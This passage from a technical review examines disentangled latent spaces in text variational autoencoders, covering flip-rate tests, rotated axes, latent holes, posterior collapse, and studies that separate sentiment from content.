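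Flip rates also need to be compared with the highest rate a perfect dimension could produce. If 90% of a corpus is in the past tense and the rest in the present, two random sentences differ in tense $2\times0.9\times0.1=18\%$ of the time. Replacing one sentence's value on a perfect tense dimension with the other's would therefore flip the tense in only 18% of pairs.

*Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (2021) offers the latent response, which measures how much an edit affects the semantic information in a sample and requires no labels or parser. The method relies on structure that is already partly aligned with the axes, and its experiments used synthetic data. Without labels, it also cannot identify which property the edit affected, such as tense.

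### Flip rates in the four-sentence corpus

The pooled codes drawn from the exact posteriors of the four sentences follow the standard normal prior, so taking a value from a random sentence is the same as drawing a new one from that prior.

With the original axes, the sign of $z_1$ determines the tense. Redrawing $z_1$ flips its sign, and therefore the tense, with probability 1/2. Number never changes because it depends only on $z_2$, which stays fixed.

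With the axes rotated by 45 degrees, the decoder produces the past tense when $u_1>u_2$. Replacing $u_1$ with a new draw $u_1'$ flips the tense only if $u_2$ lies between $u_1$ and $u_1'$. The three values are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the middle one, and the probability of a flip is 1/3. The subject is plural when $u_1>-u_2$. Since $-u_2$ is also standard normal and independent of $u_1$ and $u_1'$, the probability of flipping the number is also 1/3.

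For a rotation by any angle $\alpha$ between 0 and 90 degrees, $z_1=u_1\cos\alpha-u_2\sin\alpha$. Only the part from $u_2$ survives the edit, so the values of $z_1$ before and after have correlation $\sin^2\alpha$. Two standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$ have opposite signs with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. This gives

$$P(\text{tense flips})=\frac{\arccos(\sin^2\alpha)}{\pi},\qquad P(\text{number flips})=\frac{\arccos(\cos^2\alpha)}{\pi}.$$

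| Rotation | Tense flips | Number flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50% | 0% |
| 18° | 47% | 14% |
| 45° | 33% | 33% |
| 72° | 14% | 47% |
| 90° | 0% | 50% |

Replacing the value of dimension 2 instead of dimension 1 swaps the two columns, which makes it a useful control. At 45 degrees both dimensions give the same rates, so dimension 1 is no more connected to tense than dimension 2 is. At 18 degrees the tense rate is close to its maximum, and the rotation is visible only in the rate for number.

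The sentence changes in half of edits both with the original axes and with axes at 45 degrees, so this rate can't distinguish them. At 45 degrees, let $p=\Phi(-|u_2|)$ be the probability that a draw of $u_1$ falls below both cut-offs, $u_2$ and $-u_2$. By symmetry, a draw falls above both with the same probability. Tense and number flip together when one of the two draws is below both cut-offs and the other is above both, which has probability $2p^2$. Since $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1/2, the average of $2p^2$ is 1/6. Tense alone therefore flips in $1/3-1/6=1/6$ of edits, number alone in 1/6, and both in 1/6, for a total of 1/2.

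### Why selected examples mislead

One edit in six to the rotated code changes only the tense. Someone who makes 20 edits therefore has a 67% chance of getting at least three that change only the tense. That is enough to fill a table of examples, even though the dimension controls grammatical number as strongly as it controls tense.

Even when reported honestly, 20 edits leave considerable doubt about whether changing the dimension also changes number. With the 18-degree rotation, number flips in 14% of edits, yet the chance of seeing no flips in 20 edits is still 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 edits with no change of number.

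Random sampling avoids the selection problem. *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks* (2023) drew 200 random pairs of sentences that shared the content of a semantic role, interpolated between them, and reported the proportion of intermediate sentences that kept that content. Mercatali and Freitas summarize their traversals with only a tick or a cross for each property, so readers cannot tell how often a failing dimension failed.

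Mercatali and Freitas measured how often arithmetic on latent codes changes a property as intended. They took the difference between the codes of sentences with one value of the property and those with the other, then added it to the codes of other sentences. Their discrete model produced the intended tense in 73% of cases on dSentences and 65% on Yelp reviews, compared with 94% and 96% for negation. But these rates measure only whether the target property came out as intended. When the task was to put "the pizza served was missing a portion" into the present tense, one competing model produced "the pizza is completely wrong!", which counts as a success even though the rest of the sentence changed. Their own model changed only "was" to "is".

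### What a word-by-word decoder hides and adds

An autoregressive decoder can hide the effect of a dimension because it also uses the words it has already produced. If a sentence begins with "Yesterday", the decoder will probably choose a past-tense verb whatever the value of the tense dimension, so an edit that leaves the first word unchanged may appear to do nothing. The problem is worse if the researcher feeds the decoder the original words and measures how the edit changes the probability of each next word. In the four-sentence corpus, once the decoder has received "The dog", the verb must be "barks" or "barked", and changing the number dimension cannot alter its agreement. Letting the decoder write the whole sentence from the edited code avoids this.

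Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, can hide effects too. An edit that raises the probability of the past tense from 10% to 45% leaves the output in the present, while a rise from 49% to 51% changes it. Sampling several sentences from each code reveals the larger shift, but samples from the same code can also differ, so the baseline has to be the flip rate between repeated samples from the unedited code.

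The decoder can also make changes that the altered part of the code does not encode. In one of Felhi's examples, resampling the part of the code associated with the verb turned "a man and woman are sitting on a couch" into "a man and woman are running on a grassy field". The location changed as well, because people seldom run on couches. Felhi calls this co-adaptation, meaning that the code separates the verb from the location but the decoder adjusts one to fit the other. He distinguishes it from entanglement, in which the code itself mixes the two. He attributes co-adaptation to the independent prior, which allows mismatched combinations of verb and object that the decoder then repairs.

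The two outputs alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A further test could give the decoder the new opening, "a man and woman are running", with the original code. If the decoder still places the couple in a field, the new verb is enough to explain the change. If it does so only with the edited code, the edited part also carries information about the location. Zhang and colleagues suggest that autoregressive decoding may be why their models' scores did not match their outputs, and leave the question to future work.

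### Edits that leave the trained region

Interpreting an edit requires assuming that the decoder can handle the edited code. During training, the decoder receives only samples from the posteriors of training sentences. The KL term pulls the mixture of these posteriors, called the aggregated posterior, towards the prior but does not guarantee that it covers the same space. The latent space can therefore have empty regions, although *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) expressed the common view that it is continuous and has none.

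In *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019) found that this gap can ruin edits. They trained a β-VAE with 80 dimensions on Yelp reviews, using a KL weight of 0.35 and a training schedule that favours the encoder. One dimension predicted sentiment with about 75% accuracy, while the others were near 50%. They moved that dimension by one or two standard deviations, or to the most extreme value in the training data. The table gives a sentiment classifier's accuracy and the BLEU score against the original. CP-VAE is the remedy they propose.

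| Model and edit | Accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, one standard deviation | 26.8 | 27.9 |
| β-VAE, two standard deviations | 57.5 | 11.7 |
| β-VAE, extreme value | 88.1 | 4.6 |
| CP-VAE | 60.2 | 33.7 |
| CP-VAE without the perpendicularity penalty | 10.8 | 33.3 |
| CP-VAE without the filling penalty | 12.3 | 49.3 |

Small changes to the latent value usually failed to change the sentiment, and large ones destroyed the content. At the extreme value, a complaint about a pizza without toppings became praise for the service and the food "in charlotte". Judged by accuracy alone, this edit would have looked like the most successful one.

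Xu and colleagues tested whether the edited codes had left the trained region by estimating the density of the aggregated posterior at the codes of 1,000 test sentences. The density fell further as the edits grew larger. They also found that the high-density parts of the space formed many separate pieces for text, but one connected piece for a β-VAE trained on images.

CP-VAE splits the code into two parts and edits only the smaller one, which has 16 dimensions. It confines the mean of that part to a simplex, the set of weighted averages of a few learned corner points (a triangle if there are three). One penalty keeps the corner vectors perpendicular, which also prevents posterior collapse in this part. The other helps spread different sentences out so that they fill the simplex. To change the sentiment, Xu and colleagues move the mean to the corner for the target sentiment, which they identify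 from ten positive and ten negative sentences.

After these edits, the density hardly changed, and CP-VAE kept far more of the content than the β-VAE at similar accuracy. Without the filling penalty, the triangle was poorly covered and most edits failed to change the sentiment. These results support the explanation based on empty regions. But CP-VAE also gives the small part its own encoder, which receives averaged word vectors, so the comparison with the β-VAE does not isolate the effect of filling the space. Since an edit changes all 16 dimensions together, its success is not evidence that one dimension encodes sentiment.

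Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, dispute that such regions are empty. They define a hole as a place where a tiny step in the code causes an unusually large change in the decoder's output. They searched near the codes of training sentences in five LSTM VAEs and found holes everywhere they looked. A model trained on image captions produced "a crowd smiles at people" from a hole and "an old man plays with his dogs" from a point right beside it. Yet the sentences from holes were only slightly worse than their neighbours. For a standard VAE trained on Yelp, sentences from holes had an average perplexity of 428 under a separate language model, compared with 386 for sentences from neighbouring points and 18,241 for those from an untrained VAE.

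The two studies measure different things, low density and abrupt changes in output. Low density means that few training codes fall in a region, but output can also change abruptly where training codes are common. In the four-sentence corpus, for example, even a perfect decoder switches abruptly between past and present at $z_1=0$. Large edits could therefore still land in regions the decoder never learned, despite the finding that holes near training codes contain information.

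Taking replacement values from real sentences reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the new combination of values may be unfamiliar. In the rotated code, "The dogs barked" is $(1.13,0)$ and "The dog barked" is $(0,-1.13)$. Replacing the first value of "The dogs barked" with that of "The dog barked" produces $(0,0)$, which is not the mean code of any sentence. If the posteriors have a standard deviation of 0.6, training samples often fall near that point. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the point is more than 11 standard deviations from every mean code, and the decoder was effectively never trained on codes near it. Researchers can estimate the density at each edited code, as Xu and colleagues did, and report flip rates separately for codes as typical as those of real sentences.

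### Clean edits and true factors

If replacing the value of dimension 1 flips the tense half the time but never the number, and the edited codes stay in the region the decoder was trained on, then the decoder uses dimension 1 to choose the tense. This does not prove that dimension 1 encodes tense, meaning that it carries information about tense, let alone that tense was a factor in the process that produced the text.

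The code with match in $w_1$ and number in $w_2$ gives exactly the same flip rates. With number fixed, changing match changes the tense, so redrawing $w_1$ flips tense half the time and never flips number. But a probe on $w_1$ alone predicts tense no better than chance.

The direction of the change distinguishes a true tense dimension from $w_1$. Setting a true tense dimension to the same positive value in every sentence puts them all in the past, whereas setting $w_1$ to a positive value puts plural sentences in the past and singular ones in the present. Editing $w_2$ also reveals the difference, because replacing its value flips number half the time, and tense flips whenever number does. A study of one dimension should therefore report the resulting tense as well as the flip rate, and test whether other dimensions also change the tense.

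A dimension can pass all these tests without corresponding to a factor. Another VAE that fits the sentences equally well may have rotated axes and no dimension that passes. The edits change only the input to one trained decoder, so they cannot show which variables generated the corpus.

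## How a small latent space mixes or drops properties

The examples so far mostly assumed that a code contains both tense and number, so the only uncertainty was how the dimensions divide them. Trained text VAEs often store much less. Their codes may hold only a few nats of information in one or two active dimensions, so some properties must share a dimension and others are missing.

### What is worth storing

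Each nat of information in the code adds at least one nat to the KL term, so storing it raises the training objective only if reconstruction improves by more than the KL term increases. The size of that improvement depends on the decoder.

Suppose a decoder for the four-sentence corpus produces all words in parallel, without access to earlier words. With no code, its average loss is 0.69 nats for the noun and 1.04 nats for the verb, since "barked" appears in half the sentences and "barks" and "bark" in a quarter each. The table shows how much one stored bit reduces the loss of this decoder and of an autoregressive one. As before, match separates "The dog barks" and "The dogs barked" from the other two sentences.

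| Stored bit | Minimum KL cost | Saving, parallel decoder | Saving, autoregressive decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.69 | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| Tense | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Match | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

Number helps the parallel decoder most because it affects both words. If the latent space could hold only one bit, the VAE with this decoder would therefore keep number and drop tense. A KL weight of 1.2 has the same effect, because each encoded bit then adds 0.83 nats to the loss, while encoding tense reduces the reconstruction loss by only 0.69 nats. Above a weight of 1.5, encoding number also adds more to the loss than it removes.

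The autoregressive decoder gains equally from all three, and this holds in general for an ideal autoregressive decoder. Its average loss is the entropy $H(x)$ without the code and $H(x\mid z)$ with it, so the code reduces the loss by exactly the information it carries about the sentence. The objective therefore does not favor storing tense over match, or a grammatical property over the first word. It does not favor storing anything at all, since the reduction in reconstruction loss never exceeds the KL term. What a real model stores then depends on the weaknesses of its decoder, the course of training, and any change to the objective that exempts some information from the KL penalty.

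### Several properties in one dimension

A single dimension can hold several properties if the encoder is precise enough. Suppose a VAE has one active dimension and divides the standard normal prior into four equally likely intervals, with boundaries at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. From left to right, the intervals produce "The dog barks", "The dog barked", "The dogs barked" and "The dogs bark".

The sign of this dimension gives the grammatical number, and the distance from zero gives the tense, with the past in the middle and the present at both ends. A traversal from left to right therefore changes the tense, then the number, then the tense again. A researcher who used only a probe with one cut-off could easily call this a number dimension, because the probe predicts number perfectly but tense for only three sentences out of four.

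Noise affects tense more than number because tense has two boundaries and number has one, although fewer codes lie near each tense boundary. If the noise is small and equal everywhere, a sampled code gives the wrong tense about 1.6 times as often as the wrong number. As the noise grows, tense becomes unreliable first.

### First words and sentence length

Researchers hoped that the code in a sentence VAE would capture global properties such as topic and style, while the decoder handled local word choice. Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, tested this on news, product reviews, questions and restaurant reviews. They prevented collapse by not penalizing the first 2 or 8 nats of the KL term, and compared the VAE's loss at each word position with that of a language model without a code.

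The savings came mostly from the first few words and near the end of the text. With 8 free nats, the loss there was around half that of the language model. During training, the decoder already receives the correct preceding words, so information about the first word cannot help it predict the second. Information about the second word can help it predict the first, but Bosc and Vincent argue that such effects weaken with distance. A saving at the start therefore comes mostly from information about the opening words. Near the end, the savings reflect information about length.

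They also decoded each text from its code and checked whether the first word and the length matched the original. For comparison, they calculated how often each could be guessed correctly by choosing the most common first word or length for the text's topic or sentiment label. The table gives percentages for a VAE with 8 free nats and 16 dimensions.

| Data set | First word: VAE | First word: label only | Length: VAE | Length: label only |
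|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 29.6 | 12.9 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Amazon | 42.4 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Yahoo | 56.6 | 11.3 | 17.1 | 4.9 |
| Yelp | 53.0 | 14.1 | 33.7 | 9.7 |

The evidence is stronger for first words than for length. On AG News, the VAE recovered length less often than guessing from the label alone did. Eight nats would have been more than enough for the labels, which need at most 2.3 nats.

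A code that stores opening words can seem to encode a global property. On Yelp, a classifier that saw only the first three words reached 85% of the score of one that saw the whole review, compared with 30% on Yahoo. A probe could therefore find sentiment in a Yelp code that mainly stores the review's opening words.

Zhang (2020), in *Understanding the Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, found the same bias toward early words in an artificial language where each sentence is an ordering of the same ten words. Every word is equally common at every position, so always guessing the same word is right 10% of the time at any position. The VAEs still reproduced the first few words more accurately than later ones, and letting the code carry more information improved accuracy most at the early positions. The language has no grammar or topic that could explain the difference.

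Bosc and Vincent suggest that the cause is that the first words have the highest loss early in training and so dominate the gradients. Their most effective remedy was to train the encoder with a decoder that uses one word distribution for the entire text. Like the parallel decoder above, this decoder benefits most from information about properties that affect many words. They then froze the encoder and trained an ordinary LSTM decoder on its codes. On Amazon reviews, the new model recovered the first word about 22% of the time instead of 42%, and its reconstructions matched the original sentiment more often. Perplexity rose by about one. The results were nearly the same whether the encoder was an LSTM or ignored word order, so the decoder had more influence than the encoder on what the code stored.

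### When the code has no effect

In the extreme case, the model drops every property. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Wang, Blei and Cunningham, 2021) proves that the exact posterior collapses if and only if the latent variable is non-identifiable, meaning that the likelihood $p_\theta(x\mid z)$ of the data is the same for every $z$.

The proof uses Bayes' rule for a fixed model and data set:

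$$p_\theta(z\mid x)=p(z)\,\frac{p_\theta(x\mid z)}{p_\theta(x)}.$$

If the likelihood is the same for every $z$, it equals its average over the prior, which is $p_\theta(x)$. The fraction $p_\theta(x \mid z)/p_\theta(x)$ is then 1, so the posterior equals the prior. Conversely, if the posterior equals the prior, the fraction must be 1 wherever the prior is positive, so the likelihood does not depend on $z$.

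The same reasoning applies to a subset of the latent dimensions if the prior makes all dimensions independent. For example, if the likelihood never depends on dimension 3, the posterior of dimension 3 equals its prior, whatever the other dimensions encode.

This kind of non-identifiability is a property of a single fitted model, unlike the problem of the axes, which arises in choosing between models that fit equally well. In the four-sentence corpus, the original and rotated decoders both have likelihoods that depend on $z$, and neither posterior has collapsed, but the sentences are not enough to determine which axes are right. The plain language model, which gives each sentence a probability of 1/4 at every $z$, fits just as well, but its posterior has collapsed completely.

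Wang and colleagues' remedy is to make the likelihood injective, so that different codes always give different probability distributions over the data. Different codes can still produce the same sentence. For example, a decoder that gives the past tense a probability of $\Phi(z_1)$ is injective in $z_1$, even though it produces only two tenses. Injectivity is also a stronger condition than the theorem requires. The original process for the corpus gives the same distribution throughout each quadrant, so it is not injective, but its posterior has not collapsed.

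The decoder uses Brenier maps, which are gradients of convex functions, because they are one-to-one. One map transforms the code, a fixed matrix pads the result with zeros to the size of the output, and a second map transforms it again. The version for text also takes a summary of the preceding words as input. Training is slower because it requires gradients of a network that is itself a gradient.

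On Yahoo text, this decoder raised the share of active dimensions from 0 to 80% and the KL term from 0 to 7.2, with almost the same log-likelihood as the ordinary VAE (−519.5 against −519.7). The code carried an estimated 1.1 nats of information about the text. The average KL term equals this information plus the divergence of the aggregated posterior from the prior, so most of the 7.2 nats came from that divergence. An injective decoder also does not fix the directions of the latent axes, because it stays injective if the code is rotated first. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model as a whole may still be unidentifiable.

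The theorem requires exact equality, but collapse in practice is usually approximate and can be hard to detect from mean codes. Bosc and Vincent trained a VAE on Yelp with a KL term close to zero. A classifier recovered sentiment from the mean codes with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 81.5%, but it did no better than chance, 50%, on sampled codes. This can happen if, for example, the mean is 0.05 for positive reviews and −0.05 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of the mean then always gives the sentiment, but the KL term is only 0.00125 nats and the sign of a sampled code is right 52% of the time. The decoder receives the sampled code during training, so it can make almost no use of a property that a probe can predict perfectly from the mean code.

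### A test on sentences with known factors

Natural text doesn't come with a list of factors that researchers could use to check what a code has dropped, so Zhang and colleagues created two synthetic corpora for their 2021 study.

The first, YNOC, contains sentences about a person's job, each combining one of 10 years, 40 names, 20 occupations and 30 cities. Each combination appears in three templates: "in [year], [name] was a [occupation] in [city]", "in [year]'s [city], [name] was a [occupation]" and "[name] was a [occupation] in [city] in [year]". The second corpus, POS, has about 2.9 million sentences built from parts of speech, each with at most five possible words. Its 16 simple patterns range from noun–verb–noun, as in "dogs want cats", to patterns with adjectives, an adverb and a preposition. Another 279 patterns join two simple ones. Zhang and colleagues treated each part of speech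 as a factor, and unlike the factors in YNOC, some of these are absent from some sentences.

YNOC has $10\times40\times20\times30\times3=720{,}000$ equally likely sentences, so identifying one takes $\ln720{,}000\approx13.49$ nats. This total divides as follows:

| Year | Name | Occupation | City | Four factors | Template | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 3.69 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 12.39 | 1.10 | 13.49 |

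Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder and four kinds of VAE, each with an LSTM encoder and decoder. The codes had four dimensions for YNOC and eight for POS. The first two VAEs were a standard VAE and a β-VAE with values of β below 1 to prevent collapse. The third, CCI-VAE, penalises any difference between the KL term and a target $C$. The fourth, MAT-VAE, adds a penalty, with weight $\lambda=0.1$, that pulls the aggregated posterior towards a sparse prior, in which many values are near zero.

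The table gives averages over five runs with different seeds. For YNOC, 13.49 minus the reconstruction loss is a lower limit on the information in the code, since even an ideal decoder cannot use the code to reduce the loss by more than the information it contains. The KL term is an upper limit.

| Model | YNOC: KL | YNOC: loss | YNOC: least information | YNOC: active units | POS: KL | POS: loss | POS: active units |
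|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | – | 8.87 | 4.62 | 4.0 | – | 4.91 | 8.0 |
| Standard VAE | 0.02 | 13.48 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 19.57 | 0.2 |
| β-VAE, β = 0.2 | 4.25 | 9.72 | 3.77 | 1.0 | 11.19 | 12.03 | 2.8 |
| β-VAE, β = 0.4 | 3.44 | 10.32 | 3.17 | 1.2 | 7.75 | 13.87 | 2.6 |
| β-VAE, β = 0.8 | 1.39 | 12.14 | 1.35 | 1.0 | 5.61 | 14.26 | 1.8 |
| CCI-VAE, C = 5 | 5.00 | 9.51 | 3.98 | 1.8 | 5.04 | 15.01 | 2.2 |
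| CCI-VAE, C = 10 | 10.00 | 9.48 | 4.01 | 3.4 | 10.01 | 12.76 | 4.0 |
| MAT-VAE, β = 0.1 | 6.11 | 9.49 | 4.00 | 1.0 | 22.14 | 8.47 | 3.0 |
| MAT-VAE, β = 0.01 | 15.38 | 7.12 | 6.37 | 3.2 | 45.48 | 3.47 | 8.0 |

The standard VAE collapsed on both corpora. Its loss of 13.48 on YNOC matches the entropy of the sentences, as expected from a decoder that has learned the language perfectly without using the latent code.

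The β-VAE with β = 0.2 stored between 3.77 and 4.25 nats in a single active unit, enough to divide the 720,000 sentences into roughly 43 to 70 equally likely groups. The code could have held the name, but no two of the four factors fit in full, since even year and occupation together need 5.30 nats. It could also have held parts of several factors. For example, a code that recorded the year or name that opens each sentence would need 3.40 nats, and its single dimension would encode the year in two templates and the name in the third.

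A larger KL term did not always make the code more useful. When CCI-VAE's KL target rose from 5 to 10, the number of active units almost doubled but the loss barely changed. The small networks or the ten passes through the training data must also have limited the code, because the autoencoder's code reduced the loss by only 4.62 nats even without a KL term.

Zhang and colleagues scored every model on six disentanglement metrics. The differences between models were small compared with the variation between seeds, and no model was clearly best, as Locatello and colleagues had found for images. MAT-VAE with β = 0.01 took seven top-three places on YNOC but only one on POS, where the autoencoder took three. It also had the sparsest codes on YNOC, but not on POS. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sparsity may help disentanglement but is hard to achieve reliably.

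The collapsed standard VAE also ranked in the top three on POS three times, despite a KL term of 0.01. A high rank on these scores is therefore no evidence that the code contains the factors. Zhang and colleagues recommend the BetaVAE score as a first choice for text, partly because it agreed best with the other scores. However, it can reach 100% even when a code omits a factor, which is a serious weakness when codes are this small.

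In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the latent code to set the LSTM decoder's initial state. They compared this with adding the code to the input at every word, doing both, and adding it at every word while withholding the preceding words. To keep the KL terms similar across these setups, they used CCI-VAE with targets of 1.5 nats for YNOC and 5.5 for POS.

| Route for the code | YNOC: loss | YNOC: active units | POS: loss | POS: active units |
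|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 12.04 | 1.2 | 14.54 | 2.2 |
| Every word | 12.06 | 2.0 | 15.89 | 4.0 |
| Both | 12.01 | 1.0 | 15.98 | 3.2 |
| Every word, preceding words withheld | 12.29 | 1.2 | 16.48 | 3.6 |

Supplying the code at every word gave the most active units and often much better disentanglement scores. It did not improve reconstruction, so the model seems to have spread a similar amount of information over more dimensions. On YNOC, 1.5 nats is too little to encode even the year, so the better scores there apply to parts of factors. Withholding the preceding words did not improve disentanglement, although Zhang and colleagues had expected it to.

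**Interpolation.** To test whether good scores lead to clean edits, the researchers returned to the toy language of four letters with 20 values each. They took the VAE with the highest BetaVAE score and the one with the highest mutual information gap (MIG). In each, they moved from one sentence's code to another's, one dimension at a time. The table shows which letters changed in the decoded sentences.

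| Code | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Dimension 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal code | A | B | C | D |
| Highest BetaVAE score (β-VAE, β = 0.4) | A | none | none | none |
| Highest MIG (MAT-VAE, β = 0.01) | A and B | none | none | none |

Neither model changed C or D, and moving all four dimensions together gave the same result. The first model dropped three letters. The second mixed A and B in one dimension, which mostly changed A and changed B only once. The published paths cover only one pair of sentences per model, so they do not show how often models drop or mix letters, but they fit the other evidence on small codes. Each letter needs 3.00 nats, and the β-VAE with the same weight stored at most 3.44 nats on YNOC. The letters that the models kept are also the first in the sentence.

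### What later work has changed

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derive a threshold for posterior collapse, which occurs when the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest variance along any principal axis of the data. For the linear VAE trained on the uneven four-sentence corpus, the threshold is 1.6, the variance along the sum of tense and number. The threshold does not apply directly to text VAEs because a decoder that predicts words has no single noise variance.

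Other researchers have addressed near-collapse. Kinoshita, Oono and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network*, point out that an injective decoder can still respond so weakly to the code that the posterior almost equals the prior. They require the decoder function $f$ to satisfy

$$\lVert f(z)-f(z')\rVert\ge L\,\lVert z-z'\rVert$$

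for all pairs of codes, and prove a lower limit on the gap between posterior and prior that does not decrease as $L$ grows. Like Wang and colleagues, they build the decoder from Brenier maps.

Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, avoid that restriction by decoding a random code, encoding the output, and penalising the distance between the original and recovered codes. On images of handwritten characters, this raised the share of active units from 6% to 86%. They tested the method only on images, and applying it to text would be harder because choosing discrete words interrupts the gradients from the encoder back to the decoder.

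These methods make a decoder use more of its code, but they do not determine which properties the code stores or how its dimensions divide them. Labels can influence both. In *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, Zhang used labelled clusters of semantic-role content during training. Agents formed more clearly separated clusters than in Optimus or in a version trained without the labels. Predicates were also better separated, but less so than agents.

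## What has been shown on real sentences

Researchers who report separate linguistic properties in the latent codes of natural text have usually supplied labels during training, fixed the number of properties in advance, or designed the architecture around the property they wanted. Sentences alone do not determine the latent axes, so what each study shows depends on what help the model had.

### Sentiment and content

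One common goal is to store a review's sentiment in one part of the code and everything else in another. John, Bahuleyan and Mou (2019), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, split the code into 8 style dimensions and 128 content dimensions. They trained an ordinary autoencoder and a VAE on 444,101 short Yelp reviews and, separately, on 559,142 Amazon reviews, each with a positive or negative label. Four extra terms in the objective sort the information:

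- One classifier predicts the sentiment from the style code, and the encoder learns to help it.
- An adversary tries to predict the sentiment from the content code, and the encoder learns to make its predictions as uncertain as possible.
- Another classifier predicts from the content code which words the review contains, leaving out sentiment words and stopwords (very common words such as "the").
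- A second adversary tries to predict the same words from the style code.

John and colleagues then trained new classifiers to predict sentiment from each part of the finished code. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy for the VAE, in percent.

| Input to the classifier | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commoner label) | 60.2 | 51.2 |
| Content code | 69.7 | 69.3 |
| Style code | 97.4 | 81.0 |
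| Both | 97.4 | 81.0 |

The style code clearly predicts sentiment. John and colleagues describe the content code as only slightly better than guessing, but on Amazon it is 18 points better than guessing, compared with 30 for the style code. The classifier's accuracy implies that the content code carries at least 0.085 bits about sentiment on Yelp and 0.11 bits on Amazon, and a stronger classifier might find more. Yet two-dimensional plots of the content codes show positive and negative reviews thoroughly mixed, so overlapping classes in such a plot are poor evidence that the information is absent.

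The adversary is a linear classifier, which makes it easy to fool. In the four-sentence corpus, a code for number and match determines tense completely, but no linear classifier can read tense from it. An encoder could defeat a linear adversary by storing tense in this form. Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021), in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, describe a more general weakness. If $y$ is the label and $c$ the content code, then

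$$I(c;y)\ \ge\ H(y)-\text{(the adversary's cross-entropy)}.$$

An adversary that does no better than chance brings this lower limit to zero, but the information itself can still be larger.

The decoder uses the style code for sentiment. To change a review's sentiment, John and colleagues replaced its style code with the average style code of reviews that had the target sentiment. A separate classifier assigned the target sentiment to 93.4% of the outputs on Yelp and 82.2% on Amazon. Without the four extra loss terms, the Yelp result was 10.6%. With only the two terms for sentiment, the Yelp result was 91.2%, but the outputs shared few words with the originals (an overlap of 0.17 out of 1). Adding the two terms for content raised the overlap to 0.47.

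These edits change all eight style dimensions together, so they support a claim about the block but not about any single dimension. The published examples also suggest that the block affects more than sentiment, because both edits changed the tense from present to past. "The restaurant itself is romantic and quiet" became "the restaurant itself was dirty", and "the food is excellent" became "the food was bland". The content terms do little to prevent this, because stopword lists usually include "is" and "was". A flip rate for tense would show how often this happens, which two examples cannot establish.

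Results also depend on how content is defined. When John and colleagues kept stopwords and sentiment words in the content vocabulary, transfer accuracy on Yelp fell from 93.4% to 82.2%. Researchers therefore partly choose the boundary between style and content, and the experiment does not test whether sentiment was a separate factor in how people wrote the reviews.

### Removing sentiment from the content code

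A penalty on mutual information can replace the adversaries. Cheng, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, minimise

$$I(s;c)-I(c;x)-I(s;y),$$

where $s$ is the style code, $c$ the content code, $x$ the sentence and $y$ its sentiment label. The first term discourages overlap between the two codes. The second rewards a content code that preserves the sentence, and the third rewards a style code that predicts the label. Cheng and colleagues began with $I(s;x)$ as the third term, which made the objective symmetric in $s$ and $c$. Nothing in it then determined which code should hold the style, so they brought in the labels.

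One paper compares its VAE with its own version of John and colleagues' model on 600,000 Yelp sentences. It measures how much sentiment remains in the content codes by calculating the distance between their distributions for positive and negative reviews.

| Model | Distance between content codes | Transfer accuracy | Overlap with original (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of John and colleagues | 0.215 | 85.0 | 34.9 |
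| Cheng and colleagues, without the penalty on $I(s;c)$ | 0.293 | 79.1 | 27.5 |
| Cheng and colleagues, full model | 0.084 | 85.7 | 35.2 |

The penalty improved every measure within their own model. But although the full model's distance is also 61% smaller than that of John and colleagues' model, its edits are hardly better. So sentiment left in the content code was probably not the main obstacle to good edits.

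The uneven version of the four-sentence corpus shows what the objective rewards. Here tense is the style, and we assume the style code stores it perfectly. The table compares three content codes, with values in bits.

| The content code holds | $I(s;c)$ | $I(c;x)$ | $I(s;y)$ | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.72 |
| Match | 0 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −1.72 |
| Number and tense | 1.00 | 1.72 | 1.00 | −1.72 |

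All three score the same. A second copy of tense worsens the first term by one bit and improves the second by one bit, so the exact objective does not remove tense from the content code. A content code that copies the whole sentence reaches the optimum of Cheng and colleagues' measure of disentanglement, although they say this happens only when style and content are independent. In practice they replace $I(s;c)$ with an estimated upper bound, which may penalise overlap more heavily than the exact term.

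Any extra weight on the first term breaks the tie in favour of match, the only one of the three that is independent of tense. Changing the tense while keeping match fixed then turns "The dog barks" into "The dogs barked". This also changes the number, even though the content code contains no information about tense.

Reviews can have the same kind of dependence. If people mention waiting times mostly in complaints, a content code that records the topic also carries information about sentiment. A strong penalty pushes the encoder to describe the content in some other way, and editing the sentiment may then change the topic.

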